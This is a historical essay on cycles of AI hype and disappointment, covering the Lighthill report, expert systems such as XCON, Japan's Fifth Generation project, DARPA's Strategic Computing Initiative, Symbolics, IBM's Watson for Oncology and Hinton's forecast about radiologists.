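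Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at specific tasks such as reading print or assembling products. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which Lighthill called both "bridge activity" and "building robots", was supposed to connect the two. It covered machines that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that played games or stacked blocks. Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in A and C, and doubted that B was worth pursuing as a field.

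Lighthill thought the general cause of the disappointments was a failure to recognize what the combinatorial explosion implied. Simon and Newell had proposed heuristics because nobody could search everything, but Lighthill argued that heuristics worked only when programmers put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. Each success was therefore narrow, and the intelligence in it came largely from people. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club, mostly because of a formula people had written for judging positions. DENDRAL was good at working out the structure of molecules because its makers had studied that problem in detail.

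Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could discuss colored blocks on a table-top in English, had recently revived hopes for category B. Lighthill admired it, but observed that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to return in a larger world.

Much of this argument would not apply to a program that learned its own rules of thumb. Lighthill considered learning, but reported that nobody at the time thought it applicable to computer chess. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero became the first program to reach championship strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules.

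Lighthill's forecasts had a mixed record too. He reported that most people who studied the subject thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems that could learn from a large body of knowledge in the 20th century, and they were right. But he also described handwriting recognition as "completely out of reach", and by the 1990s machines were reading handwritten amounts on bank checks.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the longest reply. He proposed that B should stand for basic research, with its own aim of discovering which mechanisms can produce intelligent behavior, and argued that the other two categories would struggle without it. This is a good answer to the charge that B had no purpose, but not to the complaint about its results. Roger Needham and Christopher Longuet-Higgins also commented, as did Donald Michie, whose robot research at Edinburgh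 was an obvious target. In the United States, McCarthy noted in a *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited many researchers but no specific papers.

Lighthill had recommended no particular budget, but his report became the basis for a government decision to end support for AI research in all but two British universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. Confidence in the field stayed low in Britain for almost a decade. Some historians begin the first AI winter around 1973, when American military funding also fell, but the AI researcher Nils Nilsson described 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", with total funding holding up. The British cuts fit the definition of an AI winter better than the American ones.

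### The speech program that met its targets

Lighthill had also written that large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech were "wholly wasted". At that time the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was one year into a new attempt, at a cost of about $3 million a year. A study group under Newell had set its targets in 1971, and they were far more precise than the predictions of 1957. By 1976 a system should:

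- understand connected speech, without pauses between the words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room;
- handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, in sentences that followed an artificial grammar and concerned a single narrow task;
- misunderstand fewer than 10% of the sentences;
- run in a few times the length of the speech, on a computer that could execute 100 million instructions a second.

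The group gave this only a moderate chance of success. But Harpy, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University, as Simon's institute was now called, succeeded on time. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5% of the sentences in tests where five speakers asked about a collection of documents.

Harpy's designers controlled the combinatorial explosion in two ways. First, they combined the grammar and the pronunciation of every word in advance into one network of about 15,000 states, in which each path was a permitted sentence. On average, about 33 words could come next at any point, which reduced the number of possible five-word sequences from about a million billion, with a free choice among 1,011 words, to about 39 million. Second, Harpy compared the sound with many paths at once and, at each step, dropped all those that scored much worse than the best. This rarely eliminated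 the correct sentence.

DARPA nevertheless declined to fund the five-year follow-on program that researchers had hoped for. Harpy couldn't understand any sentence outside its grammar, and on the computers available it needed about a minute to process a second of speech. Systems from two other contractors understood fewer than half of their test sentences. Congress was also pressing DARPA to pay for research with a clear military use, and nobody had shown that these methods would work for speakers who hadn't learned which sentences were allowed.

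People also disagreed about how much Harpy had proved. Newell's group had specified the number of words and the error rate, but not how predictable the sentences could be, which was one of the main factors in how difficult speech was to recognize. Harpy met the target as worded, but a grammar that leaves 33 choices at each step makes the task much easier than one that leaves 300, and the target allowed either.

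## Expert systems, the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing, 1981–1993

Lighthill had complained that AI programs worked only when people put a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem into them. In the 1980s companies sold programs of this kind as expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge, written as rules, to a narrow task such as diagnosing an infection or checking an order. By 1985 corporations around the world were spending more than $1 billion on AI, mostly on their own AI departments. The Japanese and American governments had each begun a ten-year program, and investors were financing companies that built special computers for AI.

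### How an expert system works

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which holds facts and if–then rules, and an inference engine, which compares the rules with the case at hand. When all the conditions of a rule hold, the engine can apply the rule and add new facts, which may satisfy the conditions of other rules.

Suppose a program checks orders for computers using four rules:

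1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free slot, add a cabinet.
4. If a cabinet has no power supply, add a power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive for a machine whose only cabinet is full. Rule 1 adds a controller. There is no slot for it, so rule 3 adds a second cabinet. This cabinet has free slots but no power supply, so rules 2 and 4 both apply, in either order. The program stops when no rule applies. Together the rules have added a second power supply, although nobody wrote a rule that a disk drive may require one.

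Reasoning from facts to conclusions in this way is called forward chaining. Medical diagnosis programs often worked backward, as the Logic Theorist did with theorems. They started from a possible disease, looked for rules that would establish it, and asked the doctor for the missing facts.

Even this tiny example is brittle, meaning that it fails badly on cases its programmers didn't foresee. If a customer wants a spare disk drive to keep in a cupboard, rule 1 adds a controller anyway. If the manufacturer introduces a controller that needs two slots, rule 2 will put it in one. A human clerk would probably notice both mistakes, but the program contains no information about cupboards or physical size, and it will repeat its mistakes until somebody rewrites the rules.

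### XCON's savings and its upkeep

The best-known expert system did a much larger version of this job for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked essential parts, and others contained parts that didn't work together. DEC had tried several times to check orders with conventional programs and failed. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how a program built at Carnegie Mellon succeeded. McDermott called it R1, and DEC renamed it XCON.

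Configuring a typical system took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each. Trying every sequence would have meant checking 3^1000 possibilities, a number with 478 digits. XCON did almost no searching because it handled the components in an order that let it recognize the right choice at each step, so it never had to undo one. If two rules applied and one covered a special case of the other, the program used the more specific rule.

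The first version had about 250 rules, took three months of one person's work and could configure simple orders by April 1979. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed and suggested that an adequate version might take four or five months. This estimate "somehow became a commitment" to deliver, by the end of September, a program that configured at least 75% of orders correctly. McDermott delivered the program with a day and a half to spare, though it had 750 rules rather than the 500 his guess implied.

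That autumn six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 orders, or 76%, were right. McDermott corrected the program after each batch of ten, which made the test easier. But ten of the 12 mistakes concerned details that DEC's own staff didn't work out when configuring a system. Like Harpy, XCON met a precise target in a narrow task.

Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON saved DEC $25 million a year. Another common estimate is $40 million over six years. Both can be true only if most of the savings came late. DEC also had to pay for upkeep. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves, and it kept growing.

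| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 |
| September 1979 | About 750 |
| About 1981 | About 1,000 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

By 1987 about half of XCON's rules changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is some 3,100 rules a year, or about 12 every working day. DEC couldn't postpone the changes, because salespeople can't use a configuration program to order a product that hasn't been added to it. The product knowledge also became too complex for any one person to maintain, according to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993).

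The changes also became harder to make. Since a specific rule overrides a general one, anybody adding a rule has to know which existing rules might apply in the same situation. A set of 250 rules contains about 31,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. Most of these pairs could never conflict, because XCON grouped its rules by subtask, but nobody could check the rest by reading through them. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory, but the program was becoming so difficult to change that DEC designed a new rule language and began writing a successor.

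Companies that hoped to copy XCON had reason to be careful. John McDermott wrote that configuring DEC's VAX computers had turned out to be a problem of "a perfect size". The project had almost started with the older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. McDermott thought that if it had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. Time reported that for several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology.

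They learned even less from sales demonstrations. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an observer's recollections of the industry, describes the standard demonstration by Teknowledge, a prominent startup, as a wine adviser with about 40 rules. A program that small has no maintenance problem. The same observer remembers a speaker from United Airlines saying in 1984 that an in-house pricing system was gaining the airline over $100 million a year. If that was true, United may have had the most profitable expert system of the time and preferred not to discuss it.

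### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up an institute with the country's computer companies to develop a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The fifth was meant to use many processors at once and to reason. The planners' 1981 goals included machines that could hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. One target was a translation program with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

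The hardware target was a prototype that could carry out between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, at a time when a typical workstation performed about 100,000. MITI allowed three years for initial research, four for building the parts and three for completing the prototype.

The project based its machines on logic programming, in which a program is a set of statements and running it means proving something from them. One statement might be "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z". To find Ann's grandparents from a list of parents and their children, the computer tries to prove that someone is her grandparent, and the names for which it succeeds are the answer. A logical inference is roughly one use of such a statement. Different processors can work on different parts of a proof, so the method seemed well suited to parallel machines.

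In practice, running in parallel took away much of what made logic programming attractive. Suppose a program has two rules for getting to Kyoto by train, one through Nagoya and one through Kanazawa. An ordinary logic program tries the first and, if a line farther along is closed, goes back and tries the second. Going back is awkward when hundreds of processors have already done work based on the first choice. Programs in KL1, the project's language, therefore committed to one rule as soon as its initial test succeeded and discarded the others. If the chosen line was closed, the program failed, even though there was another way to Kyoto. Programmers had to guard against this themselves, although logic programming was meant to let them state the facts and leave the search to the machine.

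Adding processors couldn't overcome the combinatorial explosion, and faster computers didn't provide the knowledge about toy boxes and playpens that Bar-Hillel thought a translator needed.

By the end, the project had built five kinds of parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors. The fastest passed 100 million inferences a second, the low end of the target. The project also produced a database system, a program for legal reasoning and a theorem prover. It did not produce a machine that conversed, translated or saw as the planners had promised, and those were the goals that had made it famous. The project's hardware also had no market, because ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that they often outperformed it.

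The failed Fifth Generation project cost less than its reputation suggests. Early reports put MITI's budget at $850 million, but spending through 1994 came to a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million. In a typical year, the project spent less than 1% of what Japan's electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research and development. Its announcement prompted more spending abroad than in Japan. Britain started a £350 million program called Alvey, American companies formed a research consortium, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked Congress for a program of its own.

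### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983 with a plan to spend about $600 million in its first five years, and had cost about $1 billion when it ended in 1993. It was supposed to advance chip manufacturing, parallel computers, and programs that could see, understand speech and reason, all at the same time. By 1985 it had 92 projects at 60 institutions. Three military applications, one for each service, were meant to show that the parts worked together.

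The Army's project was the autonomous land vehicle. DARPA planned a series of demonstrations in which the vehicle would first follow a road, then avoid obstacles, then plan its own route across open country, and by the early 1990s carry out reconnaissance. The planners estimated that it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply rules 7,000 times a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100. XCON reached about 6,500 rules in 1987, but it worked from a catalog that listed every part's name and dimensions, while the vehicle would have to use a camera to identify what was in front of it.

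In 1985 the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box the size of a van, followed a road for about a kilometer at 3 kilometers an hour. Within two years it could travel 4.5 kilometers at up to 10 kilometers an hour. Its vision program separated the pavement from the ground beside it mainly by color, found the pavement's edges and steered between them. Shadows, mud and the angle of the sun could all change the pavement's apparent color, so a setting that worked one day might fail the next. The vehicle met its early milestones, and the contractors managed a few short, slow trips off the road. DARPA stopped the project before the vehicle could scout anything or meet the milestones that would have made it useful to the Army.

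The Air Force's application, the pilot's associate, was to be a set of cooperating expert systems in a fighter aircraft. They would monitor the aircraft's condition, assess threats, suggest tactics and replan the mission, and the pilot would instruct them by voice. Two teams of contractors demonstrated versions in simulators. Timing was a particular difficulty, since the pilot needed advice about a missile before it arrived. The program ended without putting an associate into service.

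The Navy's application, battle management, was the most successful. DARPA promised a system that would help commanders keep track of their forces, predict events and compare plans. A program installed at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii monitored the readiness of ships and suggested replacements when one became unavailable. The program was useful, but it did much less than a general assistant for running a battle would have done.

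The initiative's biggest success, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), wasn't among its original milestones. Introduced in 1991, DART helped planners move troops and equipment to the Persian Gulf. Such a plan has to match thousands of loads with aircraft, ships, ports and dates, and one late ship can disrupt the rest. DART let planners find the conflicts and test a revised schedule in hours instead of days or weeks. A common claim, which goes back to DARPA, is that by 1995 it had saved as much as the agency had spent on AI research in 30 years. The claim is hard to check because it depends on what the slower method would have cost in the same war, and DARPA had an interest in the answer. But the military did use DART under pressure, which is better evidence that it worked than a demonstration would be.

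Participants blamed the initiative's failures partly on poor coordination. The plan was also fragile because each application needed several advances to arrive on time. If a vehicle depends on five advances, each with an independent 80% chance of being ready, the chance of having all five is only 33%.

In 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician, took over the DARPA office in charge of the program. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply, arguing that DARPA should catch the next technological wave and that AI wasn't it. Much of the remaining money went to faster computers.

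### Lisp machines and the end of Symbolics

Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language that represents everything, including its own programs, as lists. The lists can grow while a program runs, which is convenient when nobody knows in advance how much the program will need to store. But Lisp uses a lot of memory and must keep reclaiming what it no longer needs.

The computers of the 1970s did this badly. On DEC's PDP-10, each link in a list contained two 18-bit addresses, one for an item and one for the next link. An 18-bit address can distinguish only about 262,000 locations, too few for a large expert system. Researchers also had to share computers. *symbolics lisp machines*, an insider's account, describes fifteen people at MIT's AI laboratory using one machine.

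MIT researchers therefore designed a computer for a single user, with instructions suited to Lisp. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, gives the example of a short factorial program that took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the new machine. In 1980, 21 founders, most of them from the laboratory, started Symbolics to sell such computers. Texas Instruments, Xerox and a smaller MIT offshoot, Lisp Machines Inc., also sold them.

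Lisp machines had only a temporary speed advantage. If a Lisp machine runs Lisp three times as fast as a general workstation, and general processors double in speed every two years, the workstation catches up in a little over three years unless the Lisp machine's maker produces a new design. That maker has to fund each new design from the sales of a few thousand machines, while makers of general processors can spread the cost over a far larger market. By 1987 some general computers were as powerful as Lisp machines and cost less, and software companies sold versions of Lisp that ran on them.

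Customers could also stop using Lisp once a program worked. Wright and colleagues wrote the prototype of their configuration program for AT&T in Lisp, but the finished system used C, a common language that ran on any computer with the Unix operating system.

Popular histories have the half-billion-dollar Lisp machine market disappearing in a single year, 1987. The decline at Symbolics was slower, as the revenue figures that Graylin and colleagues report show:

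| Fiscal year | Products ($ million) | Services ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Graylin and colleagues put most of the blame on management. Symbolics had no agreed goal, and interviewees described it as an AI company, a workstation company or a software company. Its researchers set the direction, and it tried to make almost everything itself, including chips, an operating system and an email program. One engineer admitted that a lot of the software "got written for its own sake". In January 1988 the board forced out both the chairman, who wanted to concentrate on expensive specialist machines, and the executive who wanted to compete more broadly with Sun, the leading workstation maker.

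The product itself was probably the main problem, though bad management may well have hastened the end. Lisp Machines Inc. failed as well, and Texas Instruments and Xerox left the business, so every maker had given up within a few years.

Private and public money also depended on each other. DARPA had paid for many expert system projects that ran on Symbolics computers, so federal cuts reduced the company's sales. An investor who owned shares in both a Lisp machine company and an expert system company was less diversified than it appeared, because both companies relied on the same government and corporate laboratories as customers.

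Symbolics filed for bankruptcy on January 27, 1993. In August 1995 it sold nearly all of its assets for about $535,000, less than two days of its 1986 revenue. Symbolics (1996) told American securities regulators that its shareholders would get nothing. Ordinary unsecured creditors, who had claimed about $11.7 million, also got nothing.

### The AI winter and the warning of 1984

Some researchers had seen trouble coming. In August 1984, at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel discussion by describing a worst case. Within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse because "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Fifth Generation would make no progress, and every startup would fail. Large companies would lose interest, research money would run out, and everybody would hurriedly rename their projects.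 McDermott said some people called this the "AI Winter". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript of the panel.

McDermott immediately added that neither this worst case nor a milder one was very likely, although people often quote it as a prediction. He raised it to persuade researchers to be more disciplined about what they promised.

The panelists disagreed about how disappointment would affect funding. Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected companies to staff their AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. The groups would disappoint, and the companies' presidents would complain to senior officials at the Pentagon. Schank admitted that he had once told a colleague certain problems would take ten years, and that ten years had passed without his solving them. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a "shakeout" among the companies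 but thought government funding would hold steady or increase.

John McDermott, who built XCON, saw no reason for disappointed customers to abandon the technology. He expected them to learn its limits and be glad of the help it gave. He argued against the warning about an AI winter, though some histories credit him with it. The weak point in his case emerged when an audience member asked for successful systems other than XCON. He named several, including one that advised on oil drilling, but didn't know how much money they saved.

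The AI winter came later and was milder than in the worst case. By August 1989 DARPA had cut its AI programs and the Lisp machine business was shrinking, but the Japanese project still had three years to run, and Symbolics did not go bankrupt until more than three years later. The land vehicle did drive, though seldom off the road. Schank was right that companies' disappointment would spread, but Schwartz's cuts came from a judgment inside DARPA, not from pressure by angry company presidents. Ohlander correctly predicted the shakeout but was wrong about funding for AI.

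Attendance at the AAAI conference fell 74%, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. That probably exaggerates the loss to research, because the mid-1980s conference was also a trade fair. Schank had called it a "show for all the venture capitalists", and many of the missing visitors would have been investors, vendors and corporate buyers. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalls that people were still concerned about a winter in 1993–95, and that AAAI's main challenge was to chart a realistic course for the field. Funding and interest both fell sharply after expectations were disappointed, so these years fit the definition of an AI winter better than the American 1970s do.

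### What the programs left behind

Companies kept using expert systems as the Lisp machine business declined. Around the end of 1989, they were running several hundred medium-sized and large systems and several thousand smaller ones. AT&T's program went into use in the middle of the AI winter. A specification for a complicated telephone switching system had usually taken seven to 14 days to reach the factory, and Wright and colleagues reported that the program could deliver a valid order at the push of a button. Banks, insurers and software vendors still use if–then rules to approve loans and apply regulations, but usually call the programs "rule engines". A fall in sales of AI hardware, or in use of the name "expert system", doesn't necessarily mean that people have stopped using the technology.

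The programs were early to parallel computing. DARPA's money helped build several of the first commercial machines with hundreds or thousands of processors, including Thinking Machines' Connection Machine, but single processors were improving so fast that few customers needed parallel machines. That changed in the 2000s, when heat and power consumption stopped manufacturers from making single processors much faster. Today's AI models run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The Japanese planners correctly predicted that AI would need parallel hardware, but they expected it to run logical proofs, and it mostly does multiplications and additions for neural networks.

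The land vehicle and Navlab, a related project at Carnegie Mellon, tested the combination of cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors that most later driverless cars used. Both projects also trained engineers, and the Fifth Generation project trained Japanese computer scientists. The Fifth Generation institute gave away its software.

After its difficulties with XCON, DEC had to train its own people, so it set up a 14-week introductory course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought the company's most significant achievement was that engineers with no experience of expert systems had learned to keep one running.

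## Watson for Oncology and the forecast that AI would replace radiologists

DEC's engineers had struggled to keep XCON up to date, and thirty years later IBM had similar trouble with Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. Specialists had to teach it those treatments largely by hand, and the treatments kept changing. The program did not do what IBM had advertised. In the same decade Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, predicted that AI would soon read medical scans better than radiologists. The scan-reading programs often worked, at least on narrow tasks, but the United States now has more radiologists than it did when Hinton made his prediction.

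### How Watson answered quiz questions

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two of the most successful champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. Contestants lose money for wrong answers, so Watson had to estimate how likely it was to be right before it pressed the buzzer. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explained the method with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

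Watson first worked out what kind of answer the clue required. It then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and drew several hundred candidate answers from the results. A quick check cut these to about 100. Watson then added each remaining candidate to the clue and searched again for passages that supported it.

More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counted shared words rated Ford and Nixon almost equally, because both names appear in the same sentence. Another scorer compared the grammar and rated Nixon higher, because the clue was about the person who received the pardon. Watson combined the scores using weights that IBM had fitted to about 25,000 old clues with known answers. It buzzed only if the best candidate's estimated probability of being right was high enough.

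The method worked very well for quizzes. After the team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, an earlier IBM system got only 13% of the clues right. Winning contestants typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Watson reached that level after about three years of work.

IBM's method for tuning Watson to play Jeopardy! depended on being able to check any change to the weights against thousands of clues that each had one correct answer. Cancer treatment has no comparable set of correct answers. Two good oncologists may choose different drugs for the same patient, and finding out who was right can mean following thousands of patients for years.

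### What IBM promised and what doctors taught the program

IBM and its partners promised a great deal, but most of their promises had no date and are too vague to score. The Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) compared one Watson project to the first moon landing. An IBM sales representative said that Watson for Oncology could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. In 2017 IBM did give a date, saying that the program would cover 12 cancers, which make up 80% of the world's cases, by the end of the year, but the number of cancers covered doesn't show whether the program's advice was good.

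The best account of Watson for Oncology is an investigation that the health news site STAT published in September 2017, republished by Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York told the program which treatments to recommend. It did not work them out from medical journals or the outcomes of earlier patients, and it searched the literature only for articles to show alongside the doctors' recommendations.

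STAT's reporters watched three of those doctors train Watson on bladder cancer. For each type of patient, the doctors had to mark treatments green for recommended, orange for acceptable or red for not recommended. They got stuck on patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, because no trial had shown what to do next, but they had to choose colors anyway. In later sessions they would add real patients' cases, but these trained the program on which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred, not on which ones had kept patients alive.

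A surgeon in South Korea noticed a mismatch between some of Watson's recommendations and the evidence displayed with them. For some breast cancer patients whose disease had not reached the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a type of drug he normally used only when it had spread there. As support, it displayed a study of patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and it couldn't explain the choice.

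Training the program on seven types of cancer took nearly six years, and it also needed constant maintenance. One conference presentation changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week, and the lead trainer, Mark Kris, admitted that updating Watson had been "a struggle".

Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient to use Watson for Oncology. By September 2017 more than 50 had agreements to use it, but only two of them were in the United States. Doctors at one of the two, in Florida, found the background articles useful but said they had learned nothing new from Watson about a lung cancer patient's treatment.

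The program was probably most useful where there were no specialists. A hospital in Mongolia's capital had no oncologists, and its general doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly every time. Advice from Sloan Kettering, even secondhand, could well have been better than what their patients would otherwise have received. But nobody had measured whether the patients lived longer, and a general doctor would be less likely than an oncologist to notice a bad suggestion.

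Medical experts working with Watson for Oncology found "multiple examples" of bad treatment suggestions, according to internal IBM presentations from mid-2017 described in Gizmodo's *IBM Watson Reportedly Recommended Cancer Treatments That Were 'Unsafe and Incorrect'*.

### The MD Anderson project

IBM's most expensive setback with a hospital involved a separate program, the "Oncology Expert Advisor". MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began work on it with IBM in 2012, starting with leukemia, and announced it in October 2013. The Texas Tribune (2013) reported that it was part of the hospital's Moon Shots Program, which aimed to dramatically reduce deaths from eight types of cancer.

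The hospital spent about $62 million on outside firms. IBM received $39.2 million, and the consultancy PwC received $21.2 million to plan a business around the product, according to a Forbes report quoted by Best Practice AI. Companies usually pay research hospitals to test their technology, but here the hospital paid. It made almost all of these payments without its board's approval, CIO reported.

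IBM stopped supporting the system on September 1, 2016. That month, the University of Texas's auditors, quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, found that no doctor was using it to treat patients and nobody had tried it outside MD Anderson. This Week Health's *Big Data Bust* adds that the project's scope had kept growing and the system never worked with the hospital's electronic records.

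The audit covered purchasing and management, not the quality of Watson's advice. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes an IBM spokesperson who called the pilot "a success" that MD Anderson could probably have taken further. Without a published test, it's hard to prove the company wrong, but MD Anderson didn't get $62 million of value from a system that no doctor uses.

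Lynda Chin, who led the project, later described technical obstacles that better management wouldn't have removed. Doctors' notes are full of abbreviations, errors and personal shorthand, and teaching Watson to read them was "a lot harder than anyone thought". There were also too few patients to learn from. Dividing even ten thousand people with lung cancer by tumor type, stage, age, other illnesses and previous treatment soon leaves groups too small to show which drug works better.

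### How often Watson agreed with doctors

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured agreement. Researchers took a set of patients, usually from one hospital, and compared Watson's advice with what the hospital's doctors had chosen. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from several countries:

| Study | Breast | Lung | Colon | Rectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
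| India | 93% | 96% | 81% | 93% |
| Thailand, past cases | 70% | 93% | 90% | 94% |
| Thailand, new cases | 72% | 87% | 95% | 76% |
| China | 79% | 97% | – | – |

In *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a study of 250 patients in Shanghai, Watson's treatment recommendations matched the doctors' in 91% of cases overall but in only 72% of stage II rectal cancers. Oncologists at one Danish hospital agreed with Watson about 33% of the time and decided not to buy it.

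The way researchers counted agreement inflates these percentages. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted agreement if the doctors' choice was among the treatments that Watson marked "recommended" or "for consideration". A program that marked three of five possible treatments at random would agree with the doctors 60% of the time by this measure. Counting partial matches raised agreement for another program, the Lung Cancer Assistant, from 57% to 79%, according to *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*. The same review lists 93% agreement for MATE, a much less famous breast cancer program.

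Perfect agreement would show only that Watson could reproduce what the doctors already did. If it had recommended a better treatment than theirs, that would have counted as a disagreement. Low agreement is also ambiguous. In South Korea the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer, and in China the main reason for disagreement was cost.

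Many of the researchers also had a stake in the result. STAT found in 2017 that all but one of the studies had IBM employees as co-authors or came from paying customers. Some later work had similar ties. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) came from IBM and a Thai hospital that used Watson. None of these agreement studies could show that patients did better with Watson than without it.

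### What IBM spent and what it got back

IBM spent about $4 billion buying health companies. In 2015 it bought Explorys and Phytel, which handled patient data, and paid $1 billion for Merge Healthcare, which made medical imaging software. In 2016 it paid $2.6 billion for Truven, which had 100 million patient records. More data was a sensible response to Chin's problem, but Truven's records came largely from insurance claims, which list what doctors billed for and often leave out how the tumor responded.

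In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies didn't disclose the price, but press reports put it at more than $1 billion. If so, IBM recovered perhaps a quarter of what it had paid for the acquisitions. That leaves out several years of revenue, and also the cost of a division that employed 7,000 people in 2017. What the buyer got was mainly databases and ordinary software, which would have had customers if Watson had never played *Jeopardy!*

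### "Stop training radiologists now"

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious that within five years" deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The five-year deadline passed in November 2021 and the ten-year one in November 2026.

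The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience and found the argument compelling, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the forecast, which was that AI would do the diagnostic task. But his advice was to stop training radiologists, and whether hospitals should do that also depends on what else radiologists do, on the law, and on how many scans patients will need.

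Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. It was reasonable to take that as a prediction about jobs, though he never gave a date for the profession's disappearance.

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* by email that the statement had been too broad. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported that he had meant only image analysis, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most images within a few years. This is a weaker forecast than the original, in which AI would do better than the radiologist.

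### What the scan-reading programs do well

It is easier to check whether a scan was read correctly than whether the right cancer drug was chosen. To build an image classifier, developers collect perhaps 100,000 chest X-rays, each labeled with whether the patient has pneumonia. A neural network estimates the probability of pneumonia from each image, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights to bring that estimate closer to the label. The network can then learn to recognize pneumonia without anyone having to write down what it looks like.

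Soon after Hinton spoke, CheXNet, released in 2017, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists in a test by its developers. By May 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had approved more than 1,000 AI applications, about three quarters of them in radiology. To get most such tools approved, a company has to show that they perform as well as a tool already on the market, but not that they help patients live longer.

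Most of the tools look for one thing in one type of image. Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. A radiologist examining a chest scan for blood clots is also expected to notice a broken rib or a tumor. Covering even part of a radiologist's daily work would take dozens of separate programs.

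Accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals whose data the developers didn't use. Scanners differ, and developers often leave blurry or ambiguous images out of the training set. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because the metal makes bright streaks in the picture.

Some of these limits are weakening. In September 2026 researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba published a general-purpose medical imaging model in *Science*, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). Wu writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) that some systems can now draft an interpretation of a scan or suggest a diagnosis.

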